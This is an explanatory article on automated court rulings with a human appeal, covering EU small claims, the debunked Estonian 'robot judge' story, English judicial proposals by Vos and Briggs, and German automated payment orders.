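# AI rulings at first instance with a right of appeal to a human judge, and other mixed designs for automated adjudication

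## What a machine's first ruling with a human appeal means

A judge usually gives the first ruling in a court dispute, and the losing party can sometimes appeal to a higher court. In recent years judges, lawyers and governments have discussed having software make the first ruling while a human decides the appeal. Similar arrangements already exist or have existed in some areas of law, mostly unpaid debts and welfare benefits.

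A *first-instance ruling* is the first decision on a dispute, and it binds the parties unless one of them successfully challenges it. A *mixed design* is any arrangement in which software and a human each perform part of deciding a case, whether the software gives the first-instance ruling alone or only prepares a draft for a judge. Journalists tend to call all of these systems "robot judges", but the label is misleading because many of them contain little or no AI. It also leaves out how the loser can get the case in front of a person, which is what matters most to the loser.

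### A €400 claim from filing to appeal

Suppose Marta, a furniture restorer in Kraków, repairs six chairs for Jonas, who lives in Cologne, and bills him €400. Jonas thinks two of the chairs still wobble and does not pay.

Marta and Jonas live in different EU countries, so she can use the European Small Claims Procedure, an optional and mostly written procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 861/2007* (2007), she makes her claim by filling in a standard form, describing her evidence and sending the form to the court in Cologne. The court has 14 days to send Jonas a copy, and he then has 30 days to respond. Neither needs a lawyer.

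If Jonas answers, the judge has another 30 days to give judgment, ask for more details, take evidence or call a hearing. If he doesn't, the judge rules without him. A ruling for Marta because Jonas did not respond is a *default ruling*. In some courts, debt cases ordinarily end in default. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026).

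Suppose the judge rules for Marta. Jonas now owes €400 and normally the costs of the case. If he still refuses to pay, she can have the authorities enforce the ruling, for instance by taking the money from his bank account, even while an appeal is running. If a private arbitrator had decided the dispute, she would first have needed *leave to enforce*, a court's permission to collect on the award.

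Whether Jonas can appeal depends on the country, because the regulation leaves that to national law. In Germany he mostly cannot. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Small claims* page on Germany, a party to a dispute under €600 can appeal only if the first court allows it, for example because the case raises a point of fundamental importance. A German act, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Zuständigkeitsstreitwerts der Amtsgerichte* (2025), raised the limit to €1,000 from January 2026. In Austria he could appeal, but for claims of up to €2,700 JUSLINE's *§ 501 ZPO* gives only two grounds, a defect so grave that it voids the judgment and a mistake of law. He could not appeal just because a Viennese judge was wrong about the chairs. Everywhere in the EU, if the claim form did not reach him in time to defend himself, he can apply for a review within 30 days of learning of the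 judgment. If the court agrees, the judgment is void.

So small claims courts do not already offer an appeal to a human judge. If a machine ruled first on Jonas's €400 bill in Cologne, with a guaranteed human appeal, he would gain a second stage that he lacks today. If a machine replaced the judge and the rest of German procedure stayed the same, he would have no ordinary route to a human.

### Five ways to divide the work

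Software could enter Marta's case at several points, and the schemes in the later sections differ mainly in which one they chose.

1. Software guides the parties: it explains the rules and helps Marta and Jonas settle, and a human decides if they fail, as at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.
2. Software drafts and a human signs, as with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator and some of the tools in China's smart courts.
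3. Software rules on undefended cases only, so that Jonas gets a human if he replies; Germany's automated payment orders work like this, and the Dutch e-Court did something similar in private arbitration.
4. Software rules on all cases of a type and the loser can appeal to a human, which was the idea behind the Estonian robot judge and came closest to reality in the benefit systems of Michigan and Australia.
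5. Software rules and nobody can appeal. No later case has this design on paper, though Michigan's came near it for people who learned of a ruling after the deadline for challenging it.

An *AI-drafted ruling* is proposed by software and takes effect only when a human approves it. An *automated ruling* is issued without a human examining the individual case, even if a human signs it. In an office with a backlog, AI drafting can turn into automated ruling without any change to the rules. Dymitruk (2025), in *AI-Based Automation of the European Small Claims Procedure*, calls this gap between official procedure and daily practice "quasi-automation".

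One reason a judge may simply approve a machine's ruling is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is workload. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the senior civil judge in England and Wales, argues in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026) that time and money will lead a judge who faces 1,000 decisions to approve what the machine recommends. In an earlier speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024), Vos credited Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, with seeing that, as a result, a ban on automated decisions is easy to get around if the machine does the calculating and then "advises" an official what to decide.

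Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on AI advice in bail and sentencing and found that the advice has had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but less so about workload, since a judge deciding whether to jail someone has more reason to stop and think than one working through many disputes over €400 bills. The timing of the software's input may matter too. Dymitruk distinguishes software that suggests a result before the judge has formed a view, which risks quasi-automation, from software that checks the judge's own decision afterwards, for example by pointing out overlooked evidence.

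Any of the five designs can also be voluntary. An *opt-in* applies the automated process only if a party chooses it, and an *opt-out* applies it unless the party refuses in time. Dymitruk suggests that the European procedure could become an automated "zero instance", a fast optional stage, and that consent would partly answer the objection that a machine's ruling is not a fair trial. This reasoning suits Marta, who chose the procedure, but an opt-out would treat Jonas as consenting even if he had never opened the letter telling him he could refuse.

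### What kind of software

Rule-based software applies conditions that a person wrote in advance. For example, it prints an order for €400 plus interest if the form is complete and 30 days have passed since Jonas received it without an answer arriving. The program does not learn and cannot read a letter about wobbly chairs. Many "robot judges" are of this type because an undefended money claim rarely needs more. Nobody disputes the facts, so the work consists of checking boxes, dates and sums, which courts had programs to do long before the current wave of AI.

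A program that uses statistical prediction might estimate from thousands of earlier repair disputes that customers with complaints like Jonas's usually lose. Courts have mostly used such tools to estimate risk, such as whether a defendant will offend again if released, and judges receive the result as advice. Using them to settle a dispute like Jonas's is awkward because the estimate is based on repairs to other people's chairs.

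Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and can read and write. They could read Jonas's letter, compare it with Marta's invoice and draft a reasoned judgment. Court tools so far tend to do less. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* describes a tool that the courts developed with the legal AI company Harvey to summarise case documents for magistrates and for people without lawyers.

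*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sketches a combined system for consumer claims under €10,000, in which a language model handles the messy documents, explicit rules determine the outcome, and ambiguous cases go to a human. The advantage is that anyone can inspect the rules afterwards.

The type of software also affects the kind of errors a judge must catch on appeal. In rule-based software, a wrong rule produces the same error in every case, so one successful appeal can expose thousands of bad rulings if someone checks the other cases. A language model's mistakes are more likely to vary between cases, so one successful appeal may reveal little about the next.

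### Four ways to reach a human

An *objection* requires the least from Jonas. The losing or responding party simply states that it objects, which cancels the order or moves the case to a human court. Jonas does not have to show that the software was wrong. The court considers the whole dispute, and Marta must prove her claim as if the order had never existed. Some proposals use a narrower version. The Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* describes an AI that would propose rulings on pretrial disputes over evidence in American cases. Either side could object to any part of a ruling, and a judge would independently decide only the parts objected to.

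In a *fresh hearing* ("de novo"), Jonas has to appeal, but a human judge then decides the whole case again without deferring to the first ruling. California's small claims courts already handle appeals from human rulings this way. Los Angeles County's *Appealing the decision* explains that a new judge hears the case and the parties present their witnesses and documents again, along with any new evidence. According to the California Courts' *Appeal (challenge) the judge's decision*, only a party ordered to pay can appeal, and someone who missed the hearing must instead ask the court to cancel the ruling.

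A *limited appeal* reopens much less. In England an appeal court normally reviews the lower court's decision and takes no new evidence. Under *Part 52 Appeals*, part of the English civil procedure rules, it allows the appeal if the decision was wrong, or unjust because of a serious irregularity. Advicenow's *Appealing against county court decision*, a guide for people without lawyers, warns that a party can't appeal just because the judge believed the wrong person, and that evidence a party forgot to produce comes too late. If Jonas forgot to send his photographs of the chairs, he has probably lost. This deference is reasonable when the first judge heard and weighed both sides. If it were applied unchanged to a machine's ruling, it would protect the software's findings of fact from the human who is supposed to check them.

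*Judicial review* is narrower still. A court checks whether the decision was lawful or reasonable, and does not normally redecide the case. Germany has a similar process for judgments that cannot be appealed. The first court must reopen the case if it denied a party a proper hearing and this affected the result. After that, a party can only complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, which considers only violations of the constitution and so would not consider the chairs.

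Lawyers also ask whether an appeal body has *full jurisdiction*, the power to reconsider both the facts and the law in the first decision. A body that hears the case afresh has this power, but a court conducting judicial review normally does not. The term will matter in the section on European law.

### Why anyone wants this, and the doubt about it

The present system serves Marta poorly because €400 will not buy much of a lawyer's time. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, reviewed the English civil courts in 2016 and found that their main weakness was very poor access for people with small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much relative to the sum claimed, and anyone who sued risked losing and having to pay the other side's lawyers too. Many such claims presumably never reach a court.

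Courts may soon receive more claims than they can handle. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, expects a "tsunami" of claims from people who use chatbots to write them at almost no cost. A chatbot drafts a claim in seconds, far less time than a judge needs to read it, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. Brazil already has a backlog of about 80 million cases. Private companies have shown that it is possible to resolve disputes in large numbers. Vos cites eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention.

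Human review at first instance can also be hasty. Court lawyers in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes to check a request for a default ruling in a debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a request. A major defect should have prevented any ruling for the claimant in 4% of them, and the sum awarded should have been lower in another 10%. The researchers then built an assistant that uses language models to check each requirement and cites the passages it relies on. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had its help were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who worked alone. The students had more time than court staff do, so the trial does not show whether the assistant would help at four minutes a case. It is still evidence that a human with software can do better than a human alone,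 at least when the human can see the source of each recommendation.

None of this settles whether the human at the later stage corrects the machine's mistakes or whether the right to a human mainly makes the automated stage look acceptable. That question applies to every scheme in the sections that follow. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), Vos says that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but that a final judicial decision is the last chance to challenge what the government did. If the human stage is a formality, no later stage can correct the mistakes it leaves.

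Software could make people more or less likely to appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on decisions by government agencies, points out that a program which explains a ruling could also tell the loser what further evidence would help and how to appeal. But an agency could also use the program to produce justifications that discourage people from appealing.

Even a generous right of appeal corrects errors only if someone uses it. Researchers found the Los Angeles errors by going back and reading the files. These were all default rulings, so the defendants, who were best placed to point out the mistakes, had never answered the claim.

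## The Estonian robot judge that was never built

The best-known example of a machine that rules first, with an appeal to a human judge, was never built. On 25 March 2019 the technology magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing an AI to decide claims under €7,000. By the time Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied this, almost three years later, the story had spread around the world. Estonia does have a heavily automated court procedure for debts, but it is older and simpler than the reported robot judge, and a Supreme Court ruling in 2023 put much of its work in doubt.

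### What Wired reported

Wired's headline was "Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So". In May 2019 *The rise of AI in the legal industry*, a blog post from the American legal services company One Legal, repeated the main details. According to the post, the Ministry of Justice was creating a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than $8,000, roughly the €7,000 in Wired's report. The software would review documents from both sides and give a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. Estonia planned to introduce it later that year.

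Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, was supposedly behind the project. He was 28 and writing a doctoral thesis on sensor data in government services. He was responsible for data across the government, not for the courts.

The system would have had to settle disputes like Marta's and Jonas's from the documents alone, which no software could do reliably in 2019.

### How the story spread

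Bournemouth University's *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019), a one-paragraph summary, appeared four days after the article. It suggested that this might be the first attempt to give an algorithm the authority to decide legal cases, and it is still online, uncorrected. The technology site Futurism also reported the news but cautioned that people would first have to overcome the biases in such algorithms. In June 2019 LexisNexis Canada ran an article by Tara Vasdani under the headline "From Estonian AI Judges to Robot Mediators in Canada, U.K.", which reads as if the judges were already at work. Some time after December 2019, Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* likened an AI judge in the Chinese city of Hangzhou to "the model presented by Estonia", although nobody had built the Estonian system.

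The story also appeared in the Estonian courts' own yearbook for 2019, in an article by the software company Net Group. The company mentioned Wired's report and the worldwide response to it, but neither confirmed nor denied that the project existed. It used the report to argue that Estonia should keep thinking about letting an AI judge make some decisions independently, for example on child maintenance, quick loans and compensation from airlines.

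Papers continued to mention the robot judge story after the ministry denied it. Härmand (2023), an Estonian judge, described Estonian court software accurately in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*, but a footnote about a Canadian project includes Vasdani's headline. In September 2023, Cantero Gamito and Gentile (2023) recalled in *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* that newspapers and researchers had advertised Estonia as the first country with AI judges, and still had to explain that the ministry was not creating one.

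### What the ministry said

On 16 February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice responded to "a lot of questions" with a short notice, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry called the Wired article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had "that kind of project or even an ambition". It was not developing a robot to replace human judges, in small claims or in any other court procedure.

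The Estonian Ministry of Justice wanted to automate procedural steps in every type of case, including procedural decisions where possible, and to replace paper and electronic files with data. It had two projects that used machine learning, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from court decisions. It did not rule out using AI to assist judges and court officials later.

The ministry that had supposedly ordered the robot judge denied it, which is strong evidence against the story, and Härmand's survey a year later supports the denial. Härmand found two AI tools in the Estonian courts, a speech recognition program called Salme and an anonymisation program called Krat, and neither makes judicial decisions.

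However, the same notice contained a plan to automate the national procedure for payment orders, which the ministry thought could become "autonomous". The ministry did not explain how Wired got its story. Perhaps someone's hopes for payment orders were exaggerated as they were retold, but this is a guess.

### How an Estonian payment order works

In Estonia, a creditor can apply for a payment order against a debtor who also lives there once the debt is overdue. The ceiling for such claims rose from €6,400 to €8,000, according to the law firm NJORD's *Uuest aastast on võimalik maksekäsu kiirmenetluses lahendada suuremaid nõudeid*. A single department of one courthouse handles these applications for the whole country. Software tracks the deadlines, generates all the documents and sends them out, with no signature and no paper file. Court officials still check some things by hand, such as the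 debtor's address, whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the debtor.

The court first sends Jonas a proposal to pay. If he objects, the fast procedure ends and Marta can pursue the money only in an ordinary lawsuit. If he does nothing, the court issues the order without considering any dispute about the chairs, and she can enforce it like a judgment.

Wired's robot judge was supposed to decide disputes in which both sides had submitted evidence, whereas an Estonian court issues a payment order only when the debtor has not objected. The software for this needs only fixed rules, not AI, as in Germany's similar procedure.

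Once the order exists, Jonas's position is much weaker. According to the European e-Justice Portal, he can appeal only by showing that the proposal did not reach him in time through no fault of his own, that something beyond his control kept him from objecting, that the case broke the conditions of the procedure in an important way, or that the claim was clearly unfounded. An arguable complaint about two chairs out of six would probably not make Marta's claim clearly unfounded.

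The procedure dates from 2006, and in its 2022 notice the ministry put payment orders at around half of all civil cases. Debtors may not realise how little human attention their case receives. The courts' website did not state that the process was semi-automated, and Härmand, who sits on one of those courts, had to make "an educated guess" from the description.

### The dispute over who may judge

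In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Banco Español de Crédito*, a Spanish case about a consumer loan, that a court handling a payment order must be able to check a consumer's contract for unfair terms even if the consumer has not objected. According to an analysis by the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026), Estonian lawyers asked in 2012 whether the ruling meant the end of Estonia's payment order procedure. Parliament made no major changes to the procedure at the time.

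Estonia's Supreme Court raised a related problem in a March 2014 ruling, which *Tarbijakrediidi aktuaalsed probleemid* (Tarvis and Volens, 2025) quotes. The court warned that people who take out quick loans typically know little about the law, so many of those entitled to protection might never receive it. It asked parliament to protect borrowers who take no part in their case, and singled out payment orders.

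Amendments in force since 2018 bar payment orders against consumers where the loan costs more than the law allows or the standard terms set too high an interest rate for late payment. Software can handle rules like these because they compare one number with another. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that courts must also check in every procedure, including payment orders, whether the lender had lent responsibly. This can't be reduced to a formula, and Estonian judges disagree about it.

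Chief Justice Villu Kõve told two committees of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, on 4 May 2026 that issuing a payment order is by its nature adjudication, according to the minutes (Riigikogu, 2026). But court officials run the procedure, and the law does not allow them to decide the substance of a case. Several county courts had therefore stopped using the procedure for most consumer credit claims, and thousands of claims had gone unprocessed in the previous year.

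Estonia's constitution provides that only the courts administer justice. If a court official who is not a judge may not decide whether a loan was responsible, it is hard to see how a program could. A right of appeal would not solve the problem, because borrowers could already object to a payment order and the Supreme Court still required the check at the first stage. Wired's robot judge would have met the same difficulty in any consumer loan case.

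Ivo Pilving, who heads the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, took a more flexible view at the same meeting. He said that machines cannot be trusted with every decision, now or in the foreseeable future, including in government agencies. But he said that using a machine may be permissible if it can give reasons for its decisions and the people affected get a hearing. Better software might one day meet these conditions, but it would not resolve Kõve's objection, which is about who holds the office of judge.

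Other Estonian judges have been cautious for more everyday reasons. At a March 2023 workshop in Tartu, summarised by Cantero Gamito and Gentile, lower-court judges complained of recurrent glitches in their information system, and some found paper more efficient. Participants stressed that human judges should remain involved in decisions. A Supreme Court judge pointed out that human judges are black boxes too, since nobody can read their minds. But participants broadly agreed that a human judge can at least explain a ruling, and that explanations from AI are harder to get.

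### The bill of 2026

The government tried to restart the stalled claims with a bill to speed up court proceedings. It would let lenders use payment orders for consumer credit again, but only to recover the sum lent plus interest at rates set by statute. Kõve gave the relevant rate as 11.5% a year, while the legal maximum for the total cost of consumer credit was 46.86%. A lender charging more than 11.5% has to prove that it lent responsibly. The payment order procedure is nearly automatic and leaves no room for such proof, so the bill excluded the extra interest from it.

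Lenders disliked this because the average consumer bank loan in March 2026 carried 12.27% interest. They warned that they would have to sue for the rest, which would cost the borrower more. The head of a debt collection company estimated that the change would affect 25,000 to 30,000 claims a year.

The bill also contained provisions on AI, which the lenders' representatives took to mean that software would assess whether a loan was responsible. Siim Juks of the Estonian association of lenders said AI was not mature enough for that. Jüri Puust, a Swedbank lawyer who spoke for the banking association, objected that the bill left the criteria to the minister, although only parliament may change the rules of procedure. He added that nobody could tell how the system would work or what it would do with people's data. The lenders had money at stake, but their concern was reasonable, because software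 cannot apply a standard consistently if the courts have not settled what the standard is. If they read the bill correctly, the Estonian government was closer in 2026 to having an AI rule on debts than it was when Wired wrote about the idea.

Kõve thought consumer credit needed separate and more thorough treatment. Parliament nevertheless passed the act in June 2026, by 56 votes to 8. Parliament's summary of the act describes simpler handling of clear-cut cases, a new court administration and higher court fees. It does not mention payment orders or AI, so it does not show whether those provisions survived the amendments.

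### Why people believed it

Estonia was a believable setting for a robot judge. Its residents file their taxes online, and 51% of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election voted online. Wired's article also described algorithms the government was actually using, such as one that checks satellite images to see whether farmers have cut their fields.

The details also made the story easier to believe. A limit of €7,000 sounds like something from a draft law, and it lies between the old and new ceilings for payment orders, so a reader who checked Estonian procedure would have found something that seemed to match. The appeal to a human judge removed the most obvious objection, since people who would have been alarmed by a machine making final rulings could regard this one as an experiment whose mistakes a judge would correct. And for almost three years the ministry published no denial that a careful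 writer could have found.

The story does harm when people cite it as evidence that the design works. The robot judge never decided a case, so there are no data on how often it was wrong, how many losing parties appealed or whether appeal judges looked at the evidence afresh. Several people in England and elsewhere now propose similar systems for small claims, but they have no Estonian results to draw on.

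The false story of the robot judge also draws attention away from payment orders, with which Estonia has more than twenty years of experience. A debtor can stop an order with a simple objection, but the Supreme Court still feared that many borrowers with a good defence would not object. Appealing a robot judge's ruling would have taken more effort than filing an objection.

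## Proposals in England and elsewhere to let AI decide small claims

Estonia's government denied ever wanting a robot judge, but in England two of the most senior judges have publicly discussed letting machines rule. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed the civil courts until he retired at the end of October 2026, expects machines to make some routine rulings, but wants this only with the parties' consent. Lord Briggs of the Supreme Court thinks the civil courts will fail without AI and wants the public to decide how far its use should go. Both have set out their ideas in speeches rather than draft laws, and neither has designed an appeal process.

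### Machine rulings by consent

Vos's standard example is damages for personal injury. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), a speech to a legal technology conference, he said that an AI could work out the sum from past awards in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge to do it. He has since added damages for medical negligence and the valuation of shares when a minority owner falls out with the rest of a company. These tasks suit software best when the parties agree on fault and the injury, and only the sum is left to decide. They are less mechanical if the parties disagree about whether the claimant will ever work again.

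In the same speech, Vos gave three reasons to hesitate. First, the courts are the last resort, and Parliament is unlikely to change the law to undo one bad ruling about damages. Second, machines may never satisfactorily imitate human emotion and insight. Third, an AI's ruling reflects what was known at one point, so the law could stop developing if people became unable to check or question the machine.

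The first of these reasons is much weaker if the loser can appeal to a human. Vos had already conceded in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), given at Durham University that May, that many people will ask why machines should not make the routine decisions if a human can still hear an appeal. He also thought that injured claimants would find damages set by a machine more attractive if they could appeal to a human.

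In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (February 2026), Vos said it is always possible for machines to decide first and humans to hear appeals, but that this raises problems about where to draw the lines. The alternative, he said, is for a judge to decide with a machine's advice, but the judge then spends time and money checking it. Vos expected people to want machines to decide their minor disputes once they saw how much quicker and cheaper this was, since most people will accept rougher justice over £50 than over millions. He thought humans should still make the final decisions affecting people's lives, at least unless the people concerned had accepted another method in advance.

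Vos was more definite by April, when he said in an Edinburgh lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), that economics would inevitably lead machines to inform or direct routine rulings. He expected courts to use machines only when the parties agreed at first, but thought that agreement would become automatic quite quickly. He also said that people should give up a human ruling only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful debate and new legislation.

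Vos's *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney in August, focused on consent. He saw no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to something like the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, but said that courts might be unable, for important legal reasons, to impose a machine's ruling on anyone who had not agreed. He also pointed out that most countries have neither built the specialised models this would need nor tested them for reliability and bias.

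It is hard to see how consent can be both automatic and fully informed. A claimant who cannot work may feel forced to accept an award today if the alternative is a hearing in two years.

Requiring both sides to consent would also limit what the scheme could achieve. Almost all of the Los Angeles debt cases would stay with the existing court, because the defendants so rarely respond.

### The French report on compensation

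In Edinburgh, Vos drew support from a recent report on AI and civil justice by the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank. The report recommends considering algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation cases such as personal injury. According to Vos, the think tank regards setting these damages as largely mechanical once a machine has access to all the relevant recent rulings.

The recommendation, as Vos quotes it, is more modest than his own prediction. It refers to the "use" of such systems, which could mean software that suggests a figure to a judge or to an insurer trying to settle. It does not specify whether the software would decide claims, and so whether there would be an AI ruling to appeal.

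### The kettle and the home

Briggs expects a flood of AI-written claims. AI already helps some judges to summarise files, do research and check their spelling, but he thinks this will not raise the courts' output nearly enough, because humans still do the main work. He also rules out raising court fees to deter claims, citing the Supreme Court's 2017 judgment striking down employment tribunal fees. There is also little money to hire judges. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned, and the backlog in the criminal courts has a stronger claim on public funds.

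Briggs calls whether AI should replace judges in some cases a "democratic question", one for the public and especially for taxpayers. He guesses that the average taxpayer would be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. This is an experienced judge's impression from conversations during his 2016 review of the civil courts, not a survey finding. He expects that the line between the two kinds of case will be hard to define and may move.

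Briggs draws the line according to what someone stands to lose, while Vos would start with tasks that are close to formulas, so they would not choose all the same cases. A dispute over a kettle involves little money but may depend on which of two people is lying, which no formula can settle. Damages for a serious injury may be easier to calculate but could determine whether the claimant keeps a home.

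Briggs also wants the principles settled before courts adopt AI tools, because they were not settled before the courts adopted digital systems. In 2016 he recommended an online court that would help people without lawyers formulate their claims, and a committee to write its rules. Parliament took six years to create the committee, which by May 2026 had still not issued any final rules. Meanwhile the courts ran their new digital systems under temporary rules. The people who built the systems in effect drove the procedure, mostly out of public view. If courts adopt AI in the same way, the public might never get to answer his democratic question.

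### Judges who only review

Briggs suggests that AI that can carry out a long task by itself could soon handle a whole case, up to a first draft of the judgment. The judge would approve the plan and then review the draft. He doubts that this would give people what they expect when they are told that a human judge will decide. He also asks whether judges who only review would develop their skills, or even keep them. This matters for any design with a human appeal, because appeal judges need to have learned how to weigh evidence for themselves.

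Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, has suggested a partial answer. He expects a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise AI, and would train future lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). Such training might preserve their skills, but it would not reduce the workload, and a smaller group would have more rulings to check per person.

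Briggs looks to Brazil for rules on disclosing the use of AI. Brazilian judges must take a course before using it. The court's internal system automatically records when they use it, but they can choose whether to mention it in the ruling. An appellant may therefore not know that software wrote the first draft, and may not think to check the ruling for the kinds of mistakes software makes. Briggs would like complete transparency about how far AI assists or replaces judges.

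Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts AI for managing and summarising large amounts of material but opposes letting it decide cases. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* quotes him as saying that judging is fundamentally human and that AI should never displace it.

### Online courts and the "zero instance"

Richard Susskind, a British scholar of law and technology, was predicting that AI would influence the courts when, as Briggs admits, few judges believed it. His best-known practical plan, an online court for claims of up to £25,000, used much less AI than his reputation suggests. An advisory group he chaired for the Civil Justice Council proposed it in 2015. Software would help people understand their problem, human facilitators would help them settle, and human judges would decide the remaining cases online. In his 2019 book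 *Online Courts and the Future of Justice*, Susskind also considered letting a machine's prediction of the result stand as the ruling.

He has not become more cautious since. *Susskind* (Rose, 2026) reports that he argues lawyers are wrong to think the need for human judgement will stop AI from taking over most of their role.

Dymitruk's "zero instance", the optional automated stage for the European Small Claims Procedure, is closer to a first-instance ruling by a machine, but the defendant's consent would be as hard to get as under Vos's proposal.

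### Who could appeal, and on what grounds

The proposals are vaguest about the appeal. In Edinburgh Vos said that human judges will surely still be needed for final appeals about people's basic legal rights. Four months later, in Sydney, he asked whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case, and left the question open. He has not specified which court would hear the appeal, whether the loser would need permission or what grounds would be enough. Briggs's speech describes no appeal route. The question did not arise in Susskind's 2015 plan because a human gave the first ruling. Dymitruk's zero instance implies the clearest route, since it comes before the ordinary court and so presumably leaves that court available to a party who rejects the result.

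Suppose Jonas and Marta agree to a machine's ruling in England and Jonas loses. If Parliament kept England's limits on appeals, a judge could dismiss his appeal without any human ever having decided whether the chairs wobble.

A fresh hearing would avoid this, but it could undo the savings. An insurance company that disliked a machine's award could appeal, and the injured claimant would be back to waiting two years. Parliament could discourage such appeals by charging a fee or making an unsuccessful appellant pay the other side's costs, but that would probably deter Jonas before the insurer. This may be part of what Vos means by problems about where to draw the lines, and nobody has yet proposed a detailed solution.

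### Whether people would accept it

Vos's main evidence that people accept machine rulings is eBay's dispute system, but this is weak evidence about courts. A buyer who dislikes eBay's decision can generally still sue the seller, so the system is more like a first stage before a human court than a replacement for one.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which laypeople rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. With everything else equal, participants rated the proceedings before a human judge as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and when participants could understand how it had reached its decision, and in some conditions they rated the AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. Their preference for humans was linked to how accurate and thorough they thought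 the decision was, not to distinctively human qualities. This is some evidence against Vos's view that people value a judge's empathy and idiosyncrasy, although people may feel differently about a case of their own than about one in an experiment.

Yalcin and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), which reports two experiments with 1,822 participants. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, which fits Briggs's guess about children and homes fairly well. The results also suggest that speed and low cost, the advantages Vos relies on, may not be enough to win people over.

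These experiments varied factors such as the judge, the hearing, the explanation and the type of case. Vos expects a right of appeal to a human to reassure people too. That is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large the effect would be. They also measured what people think is fair, and a procedure that people think is fair can still produce wrong rulings.

### What England has decided so far

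By December 2026 no government had adopted any of these plans. In England the judiciary's policy forbids them for now. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case, assess the evidence in the judge's place or exercise the judge's discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Pilots have covered tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies, and have tested how much human checking the results need (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

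The court service made a similar promise in its April AI plan (HMCTS, 2026). Ministers nevertheless want the courts to modernise. In September the justice minister Sarah Sackman said that the courts could not stay "stuck in the analogue age" while the big London law firms used the latest AI (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*).

Sir Colin Birss, who issued the position statement as lead judge for AI, succeeded Vos on 1 November 2026. Shortly before that, he told a conference that AI would need "some proper legislative basis" if it ever made decisions in place of judges (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). Birss does not trust AI but thinks people can use it safely if they remember not to trust it. He considers it safe for summarising a text the reader already knows, and he and some other judges ask it to look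 for inconsistencies in judgments.

He suggests a much simpler remedy than an AI judge for the flood of AI-written claims. He would limit people without lawyers to perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many supporting documents as they like. One such litigant had recently filed a 300-page written argument. A page limit would save judges a lot of reading but would not reduce the number of disputes they have to decide.

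## Automated payment orders in Germany and the European Union

German courts have used software to issue payment orders since 1982. In this procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, a court orders a debtor to pay without checking whether the debt exists, but a debtor who objects in time can have a human judge decide. The European Union has a similar procedure for cross-border debts, and its rules expressly allow courts to automate the examination of claims. Neither procedure needs AI. Their main weakness is that nobody reads the contract unless the debtor objects, so unfair terms can go unnoticed.

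### From the application to the bailiff

Suppose Marta wants a German payment order for her €400. *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*, an official guide from the Europäisches Justizportal, sets out the steps. Claimants in Germany apply to the central payment order court for their state, but Marta lives in Poland, so she applies to the local court in Wedding, Berlin. She fills in a form with the names, the sum and a short description of the claim. She needs no lawyer and sends no evidence, and there is no upper limit on the amount.

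The fee is half the standard court fee, according to the FIM-Portal, a government database of public services. For a claim as small as Marta's, a minimum charge of just under €40 applies instead. An ordinary lawsuit costs three times the standard fee.

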